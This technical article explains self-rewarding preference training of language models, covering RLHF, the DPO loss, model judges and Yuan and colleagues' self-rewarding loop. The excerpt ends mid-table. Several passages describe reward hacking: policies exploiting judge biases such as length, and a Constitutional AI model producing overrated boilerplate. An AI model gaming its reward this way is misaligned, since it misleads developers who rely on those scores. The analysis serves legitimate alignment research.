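# Self-rewarding and self-play training of language models

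## Preference training and the case for letting a model judge itself

Self-rewarding training improves a large language model by having it write several responses to a request, judge them, and learn from its own judgments. The name comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. The method is a form of preference training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by showing it which of two responses is better. People usually supply those comparisons, either directly or through a second model trained to imitate their judgments. Self-play is a closely related method in which the model's opponent or partner is a copy or an earlier version of itself.

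### From human rankings to a reward

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's method for training a model to follow instructions, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted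 the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, using 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Even in RLHF, the policy (the model in its role as writer of responses) gets its reward directly from another model. People contribute a step earlier, by ranking the responses used to train that model.

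The reward model rests on an assumption about how preferences arise, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers the first with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance. Training looks for the rewards that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, and the reinforcement-learning step then maximises

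$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The second term penalizes the policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises without a matching rise in the quality it stands for.

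### The DPO loss, with numbers

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has a best solution that one can write down, in which the policy equals the reference reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turned round, the same formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

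Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the difference is all that Bradley–Terry needs. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It is easiest to read with a short name for the shift in a response's log-probability, $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

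$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of these triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole response $y$ under the policy, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the frozen reference. The shift $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a given shift counts, and $\sigma$ turns the resulting margin into a probability that the chosen response is preferred.

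With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$, because the policy equals the reference at the first step and both shifts are zero. Suppose training then raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 nats (natural-log units), making it about 7.4 times as likely, and lowers the rejected response's by 3, making it about one-twentieth as likely. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = -\log 0.622 = 0.474$.

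The gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the policy currently orders it. In the example that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.378, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly contributes less to the update. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it is still 0.474 if the chosen response falls by 1 nat and the rejected one by 6. The formula is the same whether a person, a reward model or the policy itself decided which response was $y_w$.

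### Going round more than once

Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, often written by another model. As training proceeds, the policy's outputs become less like the responses in that set. As a remedy, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes sampling several responses per prompt from the current policy, scoring them with a reward model, pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, applying the DPO loss, and repeating with fresh samples. Each pass of generating, judging and retraining is a round. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the large-batch version of this method as iterative DPO, using an external reward model that stayed fixed throughout.

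The reference usually changes between rounds too. The policy from one round becomes the reference for the next, or $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t+1)} = \pi_t$ in the notation of *TPMM-DPO* (2026). The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round but no longer ties it to its original starting point. If noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, the next round uses the distorted policy as its reference.

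*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beat one-shot DPO across model sizes. Fresh samples may not be the only reason, because the iterative method also keeps an explicit preference model. In the same experiments, that model fitted held-out preferences better than the implicit one inside DPO, which could account for part of the gap. If so, the gains from iterating depend a good deal on what labels the samples.

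### A language model as the labeller

The cheapest way to label preferences is to prompt an existing language model to judge the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice. It distinguished three formats: the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, it scores a single answer, or it also receives a correct solution to compare against. A judge that works without the correct solution is called reference-free. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

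The same study also found weaknesses in the judges. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when the order of two similar answers was swapped, and Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91.3% of trials and GPT-4 in 8.7%. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt, 6 times when told to reason first, and 3 times when given a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve such problems when asked them separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

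Model judges did worse on later tests with harder pairs. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a GPT-4o judge that first wrote its own reference answer scored between about 51% and 75%, depending on the category, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Constitutional AI

Language models were labelling preference data before anyone repeatedly trained a model on its own judgements of its responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. People instead supplied a "constitution" of 16 written principles and a few worked examples. In the first, supervised phase, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses to provocative prompts using those principles, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites.

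In the second phase, the real forerunner of self-rewarding training, the fine-tuned model generated two responses to each prompt. A feedback model received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The relative probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" became the label, so an uncertain judgement counted for less than a confident one. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The team trained a separate preference model on the mixture, then kept it fixed while using reinforcement learning to optimise the assistant against it.

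Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With too much training, the model became harsh or ended its replies to hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model evidently gave such sentences high scores, so the policy learned to produce them.

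### How the field keeps score

Four benchmarks recur in papers on self-rewarding training.

- AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 Turbo grader prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, over 805 instructions typical of chatbot users.
- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, consists of 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts drawn from the voting site Chatbot Arena; a strong model such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline's, in both orders.
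- MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, checks 541 prompts for obedience to 25 kinds of verifiable instruction, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. An ordinary program does the grading.

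Papers often report AlpacaEval 2 results as a length-controlled win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. Telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose had moved its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but moved the corrected rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

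### What counts as self-rewarding

Strictly, a method is self-rewarding only if the policy and the judge (the model acting as evaluator) share weights or start from the same model. In the second case, the judge can be a separate copy of the starting model.

This excludes feedback from a different and usually stronger model, since any improvement might then consist of knowledge transferred from the stronger model. It also excludes external reward models, such as those of InstructGPT and the original iterative DPO, which bring human rankings into the training loop. Finally, it excludes rewards from automatically checked answers, where a program compares a result with a known solution or runs code against tests. Even when a check takes little human effort, its evidence comes from outside the model.

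Constitutional AI is hard to classify as self-judgment. Bai and colleagues say in one place that the harmlessness labels come from the language model itself and in another that they come from an independent model. In either case, the policy is rewarded by a fixed preference model trained on those labels and on human helpfulness labels, so the reward cannot change as the policy does. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat even self-rewarding models as a boundary case between human-grounded evaluation and rewards that no longer depend on it, because many of them still begin with supervised training, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed. Methods differ in how much of this outside help they use.

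### The argument in five steps

Yuan and colleagues argued for letting a language model judge its own outputs because human preference data may cap a separate reward model at human level, and a reward model frozen before training starts cannot improve along with the policy.

1. A model can rank its own responses better than chance.
2. Training on those rankings improves the responses and not only their scores.
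3. The judge improves along with the policy, or developers can train it to.
4. The judge's errors do not grow as the policy is optimised against them.
5. Therefore the loop can pass the quality of the human labels it began with.

Step 1 requires only modest accuracy from the judge. If the judge's mistakes are random, a modest majority of correct labels over thousands of pairs still moves the policy in the right direction. The intuition is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and Rafailov and colleagues note that human comparisons are indeed often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The mathematics questions that GPT-4 could solve but not grade are a counterexample. The 80% agreement with humans also does not carry over directly to a model judging its own answers, because much of that evidence concerns answers by different models. Two samples from one model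 are more alike, as were the pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed. Pairing the best-scored sample with the worst helps by widening the gap between them.

Step 2 fails if the judge rewards a trait that merely correlates with quality. Length is the trait most often suspected, and the AlpacaEval figures show how much length alone can change a score.

For step 3, Yuan and colleagues argue that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at judging. This assumes that the improvement transfers, because when the preference pairs contain only responses to users, the DPO loss does not directly reward correct verdicts. Whether judging also improves therefore has to be measured. Bai and colleagues had already stated a similar condition for AI supervision in general, that the supervisor's ability must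 keep pace with that of the model it supervises and its aims must remain the intended ones.

The argument depends most on step 4, which is also its least intuitive step. Optimisation favours whatever the judge overrates, so random errors average out while systematic ones accumulate. A judge that shares the policy's weights may well share its misconceptions, in which case it will approve the mistakes the policy tends to make. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that change together can adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

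The conclusion needs all four steps. Without steps 3 and 4, the argument supports only a gain that lasts until the model has learned all it can from a fixed judge. The full conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "superhuman feedback" suggests. Yuan and colleagues raised the possibility of reward models better than any that could have been trained from the original human-written seed data alone, and they expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

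## The self-rewarding loop, in which one model answers, scores and retrains

Yuan and colleagues start with Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and a small amount of human-made seed data. Fine-tuning on this data produces a first model, M1, that can both answer requests and grade answers. M1 writes responses to new prompts and grades them, and DPO training on the resulting preference pairs turns it into M2. M2 then does the same to produce M3. The researchers call this three iterations, but M1 has learned only from the seed data, so the headline results rest on two rounds of self-judging.

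### Teaching one model to answer and to grade

All the seed data comes from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote the assistant's replies and ranked them. To teach the model to answer, the team used 3,200 English examples, taking only first exchanges with top-ranked replies. The baseline is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on these examples alone.

The grading examples took more work to create, because Open Assistant has human rankings but no scores out of five or written reasons. The team had the baseline model write evaluations, each with a justification and a score, and kept only those where the order of the scores matched the human ranking. They also removed some of the evaluations that gave a 4, because it was the most common score. This left 1,630 training examples. M1's skill as a judge therefore comes partly from human preference data, because it was trained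 only on evaluations that agreed with human rankings.

The rubric is additive. A response starts at zero and earns a point for each of the following:

1. It is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question usefully, even if it reads like a blog post or a search result.
4. It is clearly written as an AI assistant's reply, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
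5. It fits the question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the score. In one training example from Yuan and colleagues, a contributor answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be an enthusiastic human posing as an assistant. The answer received one point out of five, for relevance.

The wording of the rubric strongly affected how well the judge agreed with people. The team had first tried a multiple-choice rubric from earlier work, which describes five levels of quality and asks the judge to pick one. With that rubric, the baseline model agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for the additive version. Guessing would give 50% if there were no ties. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, but the rank correlation with human judgements was also negative, at −0.18, so the multiple-choice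 scores tended to run against the human ones. The team attributes the additive rubric's advantage to its splitting the task into smaller checks. Later training in the loop changed the judge's agreement with people by much less than this 38-point difference, which came from people rewriting a prompt.

Learning to grade did not seem to make M1 worse at answering. When GPT-4 compared its answers with the baseline's on 256 test prompts, M1 won 30.5% of the comparisons, the baseline won 30.9%, and the rest were ties.

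### One prompt through the loop

Suppose one of the new prompts is "Why does the Moon always show us the same face?" M1 samples four responses, with enough randomness to make them differ. It then grades each response three times, and the team averages the three scores because they also vary from one sample to the next. The scores below are invented.

| Response | What it contains | Three scores | Average |
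|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Moon turns once per orbit, with an account of how tides slowed its spin | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |
| B | The Moon turns once per orbit, with no account of why | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | One correct sentence | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
| D | A fluent paragraph claiming that the Moon does not turn at all | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |

The responses with the highest and lowest average scores form the preference pair, so A is the chosen response and C the rejected one. DPO then raises the probability of A relative to C. Training does not use B or D. DPO uses only the fact that A scored higher than C, so a gap of 1.67 points has the same effect as a gap of 0.33.

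In this example the judge has overrated D, an incorrect answer. The mistake does little immediate damage, because D's score is in the middle and D is left out of the pair. But this also means the policy isn't trained against the false claim. From this prompt, it learns to prefer a full correct answer to a terse correct one.

The team drops a prompt if all four responses have the same average score. Averaging makes such ties rarer, but it also lets a single score create a pair. If eleven of the twelve scores are 4 and the last is 5, one response averages 4.33, the others average 4.00, and the prompt yields a training example.

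Some real pairs were also close in quality. Yuan and colleagues print both responses to a first-round prompt asking for tips on taking better smartphone photos. Both list the same eight tips, beginning with a clean lens and ending with editing, though two are in a different order. The chosen response also names three editing apps and adds a closing sentence about practice and experiment. A person might well prefer it, but only slightly. If the judge habitually favours closing summaries, training on pairs like this one teaches the policy to write them.

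The first round used about 5,000 prompts, which required some 60,000 separate gradings, and produced 3,964 pairs. The second used about 15,000 new prompts and produced 6,942 pairs. The share of prompts that produced a pair fell from roughly four in five to less than half. The paper does not discuss this drop. One plausible cause is that M2's responses, or its scores for them, had become more uniform, in which case the loop already had fewer differences to learn from.

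### The models outside the loop

M1 and M2 wrote and graded all the responses in the preference pairs, but other models did two important jobs.

A fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's assistant version of the same base model, wrote the new prompts. It saw eight examples at a time, six from the human seed data and two from earlier generated prompts, and wrote more in the same style. Filters then removed prompts that were too similar to existing ones, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat with more than a million human annotations, so the prompts brought in some indirect human influence. Llama 2-Chat was probably not needed, because M1, M2 and M3 all produced new prompts when asked in each of 30 trials, although M2 and M3 tended to carry on and answer them. The team used a fixed pool of prompts to save time.

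The team used Claude 2, an outside model from Anthropic, to decide when to stop each round of DPO training. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model's current weights) every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's responses to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous one. This check could end a round before training against a flawed judge did visible damage, so the experiment leaves open whether self-judging is stable without it.

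GPT-4 did most of the final evaluation, but it supplied no training signal.

Reimplementations of the method can easily add outside help of this sort. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used the same additive rubric but took its evaluation examples from Llama 3 70B Instruct, keeping those in which the preferred response scored higher. A judge trained on evaluations from a newer and stronger model is further from self-rewarding in the strict sense than M1 was.

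### How the responses changed

On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 20.44% for M3. M3, whose training used 3,200 human-written examples, scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%), the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%) and Llama 2-Chat 70B (13.87%), which had the same base model and far more human data. These competitors are all from 2023, so the ranking is now of historical interest, but the change from M1 to M3 is still relevant to the argument for self-judging.

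| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Mean response length on AlpacaEval (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, overall (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
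| ARC-Challenge, science questions (%) | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions, factual recall (%) | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The results look even better in direct comparisons between successive models. On the 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred M2 to M1 in 55.5% of cases and M1 to M2 in 11.7%. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%.

M3's responses were more than twice as long as M1's (second row of the table), and the win rates are not corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues got a 40-point swing from verbosity alone, so length could in principle account for all of M3's 10.5-point gain. Or the longer answers may have been better because they covered more. Yuan and colleagues mention length as a possible factor in the results. The rubric both encourages and discourages length, since the fourth point rewards comprehensive answers and the fifth is only for answers without padding.

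Human readers provided a partial check on GPT-4's judgments. For 50 of the test prompts, three of the authors compared each model's response with the baseline's, without knowing which was which, and the majority verdict counted. M3 won 33 comparisons and lost 9, M2 won 28 and lost 10, and M1 won 14 and lost 23. GPT-4 had rated M1 and the baseline as level, though chance could explain that discrepancy in so small a sample. The improvement from M1 to M3 is much too large to be due to chance, and it shows that the gains did not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. It is weaker evidence that they did not depend on length, because people often prefer longer answers too. The readers had also designed the method, and hiding the labels protects less against bias when one model's answers are noticeably longer.

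When the team sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by topic, the win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning. They concluded that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. On MT-Bench, the reasoning score fell from 5.30 for the baseline to 4.35 for M1 and had recovered only to 4.80 by M3. The team attributes the weak results to the seed prompts, which contain few reasoning problems. Another possible reason is that the judge cannot tell a correct derivation from a wrong one, in which case adding mathematical prompts would not fix the problem. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also finds that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge single reasoning steps instead of whole responses.

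The team also ran nine standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, scored against fixed answer keys. Scores fell on seven of the nine between M1 and M3. Most of the losses were small, but the score on the easier set of ARC science questions dropped by almost 6 points. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained and note that RLHF had caused similar regressions. They also point out that several of these benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options, which is far from what the loop trains. That is a fair explanation, but it does not apply to GSM8K, which requires the model to produce an answer. M3 scored 2.6 points below M1 on that benchmark, though still well above the baseline.

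Training on self-made rankings improved the responses in ways that people noticed, at least for the open-ended requests of ordinary chatbot users. The two rounds of training brought no general improvement on questions with a checkable answer, and some decline.

### How the judge changed

The team tested the model's judging on 531 held-out Open Assistant examples by counting how often its scores put a pair of responses in the same order as the human rankings.

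| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement with human rankings (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Whole ranking exactly right (%) | 10.1 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

M1 agreed with people on almost four pairs in five, but this does not establish that it could rank its own responses better than chance. People wrote the responses in this test, and they differ in knowledge, effort and style. In the loop, M1 had to rank four samples of its own writing, which can be as similar as the two photography answers. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often the judge ordered such samples as a person would. Human readers preferred the models trained on its rankings, which is the best evidence, though indirect, that it ranked such samples better than chance.

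The table also offers evidence on whether the judge improves along with the policy. Between M1 and M3, pairwise agreement rose by 3 points, although neither round of training included examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because, as they had argued, getting better at following instructions also makes a model better at judging. This is the paper's most original claim, and the evidence for it is suggestive but weak. If each of the 531 examples is one response, and a prompt has 2.85 responses on average, the test covers about 500 pairs. Three points would then be about 15 pairs, and the sampling error on each percentage would be nearly 2 points.

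Which stage of training appears to have improved the judge most also depends on the measure. By pairwise agreement, most of the improvement came from the human-filtered evaluation examples, which added 13.6 points before any self-judging took place. By rank correlation, those examples added only 0.026, while the two self-judged rounds added 0.070. The difference may come from how each measure handles ties, since the judge often gives several responses the same score. On another measure, M3 did slightly worse than M2. People had ranked first 43.2% of the responses to which M3 gave full marks, compared with 44.3% for M2.

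*Self-Rewarding Language Models* maps the training data by similarity and finds that evaluation examples lie far from ordinary requests. The paper uses this distance to explain why learning to grade did not harm M1's answers. But if the two tasks are that separate, it is less clear why practice in answering should improve grading. Transfer might run in only one direction, though the experiment does not test this. Later methods train the judge directly instead of relying on transfer.

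### What happens when parts are missing

The team ran the loop again from a model trained on the 3,200 answering examples but none of the evaluation examples. As a judge, this model often failed to give a score in the required format, and when it succeeded the score was usually 4. With so many ties, the same number of prompts yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the full version. The resulting models still improved on the baseline, but they fell far behind M2 and M3, and the gap widened in the second round.

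This is the clearest sign of how much the human rankings contributed. The untrained judge agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs, which should be enough for the slow progress the team saw. But when a judge gives most answers the same score, the loop has very few pairs to train on, however accurate the judge is when scores differ. The full version had both a more accurate judge and many times more pairs, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

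Another variant used no rejected responses. The team took 11,254 responses to which the model had given full marks and added them to the ordinary fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, and the other settings the team tried did not help either. In this experiment, at least, the gain came from contrasting good responses with rejected ones, not from the good ones alone. The model can already write its top-scored responses, so imitating them adds little, while a preference pair also trains it away from the rejected response.

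### After the second round

The published version of the paper adds one more round, which Yuan and colleagues report raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 22.97%. The successive gains were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and the authors expect the improvement to stop altogether. They do not report this fourth model's accuracy as a judge. The gains could be levelling off because the policy had learned most of what it could from a nearly fixed judge. Alternatively, the judge could have kept improving but found fewer differences between responses as they grew more similar. The win rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

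Smaller models have fared worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, for three iterations using either a prompted judge or a different kind of self-computed score. Under both methods, the length-controlled win rate dropped in the third iteration. Its authors suspect this was partly because they reused the same prompts in every iteration, whereas Yuan and colleagues always used new ones. The study also corrected for length, so its decline is not directly comparable with the slower rise to 22.97%.

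Yuan and colleagues hope the method will work well beyond this range. Their conference slides start from the problem that people find it harder to compare responses as models improve, especially long responses that call for expertise. M3 was far from that point, since people could still rank its answers. The team assessed its judging by agreement with human rankings, which cannot show whether a judge is better than the people who made them. They also did not train a separate reward model on the same seed data and run it through the same loop, which would have tested their more modest suggestion that a self-rewarding model could surpass one.

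"Self-Rewarding Language Models" acknowledges other gaps. The experiments used one base model, one set of seed data and one sequence of training rounds. They included no safety evaluation, and the scoring rubric has no safety criterion. The paper also leaves open whether reward hacking can occur in the loop and under what conditions. Testing this would require training past the point where Claude 2's evaluations were used to stop it, and checking whether the judge's scores diverge from independent human scores.

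## What the model's own score can consist of

Yuan and colleagues had the model mark each response out of five. A model can rate its own responses in other ways, and different methods often give conflicting ratings. An example shows why. A model samples two responses to the prompt "A coat costs £80. The shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts it by 25%. What does the coat cost now?"

- Fluent and wrong: "The shop raises the price by 25% and then lowers it by the same 25%. Because the two changes are equal and opposite, they cancel out, and the coat costs £80, just as it did at the start."
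- Clumsy and right: "25% up so thats 100, then its 25 percent of the 100 not the 80, 25 off. 75"

The scores for these two responses are invented, and chosen to show how each kind of self-reward can go wrong.

### A mark for one response, or a verdict on two

A rubric score measures how well one response, read alone, meets a list of written criteria, only some of which depend on truth. Under the five-point rubric, the fluent response earns the point for clear, assistant-like writing and the clumsy one does not. Unless the judge calculates the price itself, the fluent but wrong response scores 4 and the clumsy but correct one scores 3. If the judge does calculate it, the order should reverse, but the prompt contains no sign that another sample reached a different price.

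Whole-number marks also produce ties, especially when a judge favours one mark near the top. If a judge gives 60% of responses a 4, 20% a 3 and 20% a 5, two responses marked independently tie 44% of the time. In training, a tie only means losing a training pair, but in tests ties can make the judge look better than it is. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* leaves tied pairs out when it measures accuracy, so a judge that gives most pairs equal marks can still score well.

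A pairwise verdict records which of two responses the judge model picks when given both. The judge can write its verdict, or a developer can read the probability it assigns to one response's label. Reading the probability takes less compute, but it does not let the judge reason first, which had helped GPT-4 reject wrong solutions.

The judge's score can also depend on the order of the responses. Suppose the judge gives the fluent response a 0.90 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. If a response must win in both orders, the result is a tie. If the developer averages the two probabilities, the fluent response wins with 0.65. Both rules address the judge's bias toward the first response, but they don't correct its arithmetic.

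Still, a comparison has one advantage on this prompt: £80 and £75 cannot both be right, and seeing them side by side may lead the judge to check. But comparisons require many more judgements as the number of responses grows. Comparing four responses in both orders takes 12 judgements, the same number that Yuan and colleagues used to mark four responses three times each. Comparing ten takes 90, while marking them three times each takes 30.

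### The implicit reward

DPO supplies a score that needs no judging prompt at all. Its reward formula, without the term that cancels in comparisons, also works on responses the model has not trained on:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This implicit reward measures how much more likely training has made a response, by comparing the response's log-probability under the trained model with its log-probability under the reference model.

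Suppose the reference model gives the fluent response a log-probability of −60 and the clumsy one −85, and the trained model gives them −52 and −80. The trained model's raw log-probability favours the fluent response by 28 nats, but 25 of those were there before training and cancel in the implicit reward. The log-probabilities rose by 8 and 5 nats, which gives rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$. The Bradley–Terry model turns these into a 57% preference for the fluent response, which is the wrong answer. The implicit reward therefore favours whatever resembles the responses that earlier training rewarded, rather than fluent text as such, so it will favour polish if the earlier preference pairs did.

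The implicit reward can generalise poorly beyond the pairs it was trained on. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit reward models and ordinary ones, which add a small scoring layer to the network, on the same preferences and the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models did worse on paraphrased or translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. They attribute this to the implicit reward being tied to particular words, so that raising the reward of one response can leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of another that means the same thing. For example, training a model to prefer a well-written derivation of £75 may not raise its reward for "25 off. 75". An earlier comparison on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, *On the Limited Generalization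 Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), also found implicit models consistently less accurate.

Razin and colleagues showed that a score built from the probability of writing a response can recognise correct responses that the model is still very unlikely to write. To separate right from wrong responses by a reward margin $\delta$, a model need not raise the probability of the right ones by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is 148, which raises a one-in-a-billion response to roughly one in seven million. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to tell valid round tours of a network from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, but never wrote a valid tour itself. However, the training labels were all correct, and a self-rewarding loop has no such labels.

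For small models, the implicit reward often beats a prompted judge. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.15% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds with the implicit reward, compared with 10.74% with rubric scores. This does not contradict Razin and colleagues, because they compared the implicit reward with reward models trained on the same data, and a 7-billion-parameter model following a rubric is a much weaker judge than those.

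### Agreement among many answers

On questions with a short final answer, the model can do without a judge of any kind. It samples many responses, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label:

$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a\}$$

Here $m$ is the number of samples and the sum counts votes for answer $a$. Responses that match the majority receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, in which each matching response can be paired with a non-matching one to form a preference pair, with the matching response as the chosen one and the other as the rejected one.

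Style doesn't affect this reward, because the program checks only the final number. If 20 of 33 samples give £80 and 13 give £75, the clumsy response again gets nothing, this time because £80 wins the vote. That answer is wrong, but it comes from a mistake the model usually makes.

| Self-reward | What it measures | Result on the example | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | How well one response meets written criteria | Wrong answer, 4 to 3 | A judge that does the sum |
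| Pairwise verdict | Which of two responses the judge prefers | Wrong answer with 0.65, or a tie | A judge that checks why the prices differ |
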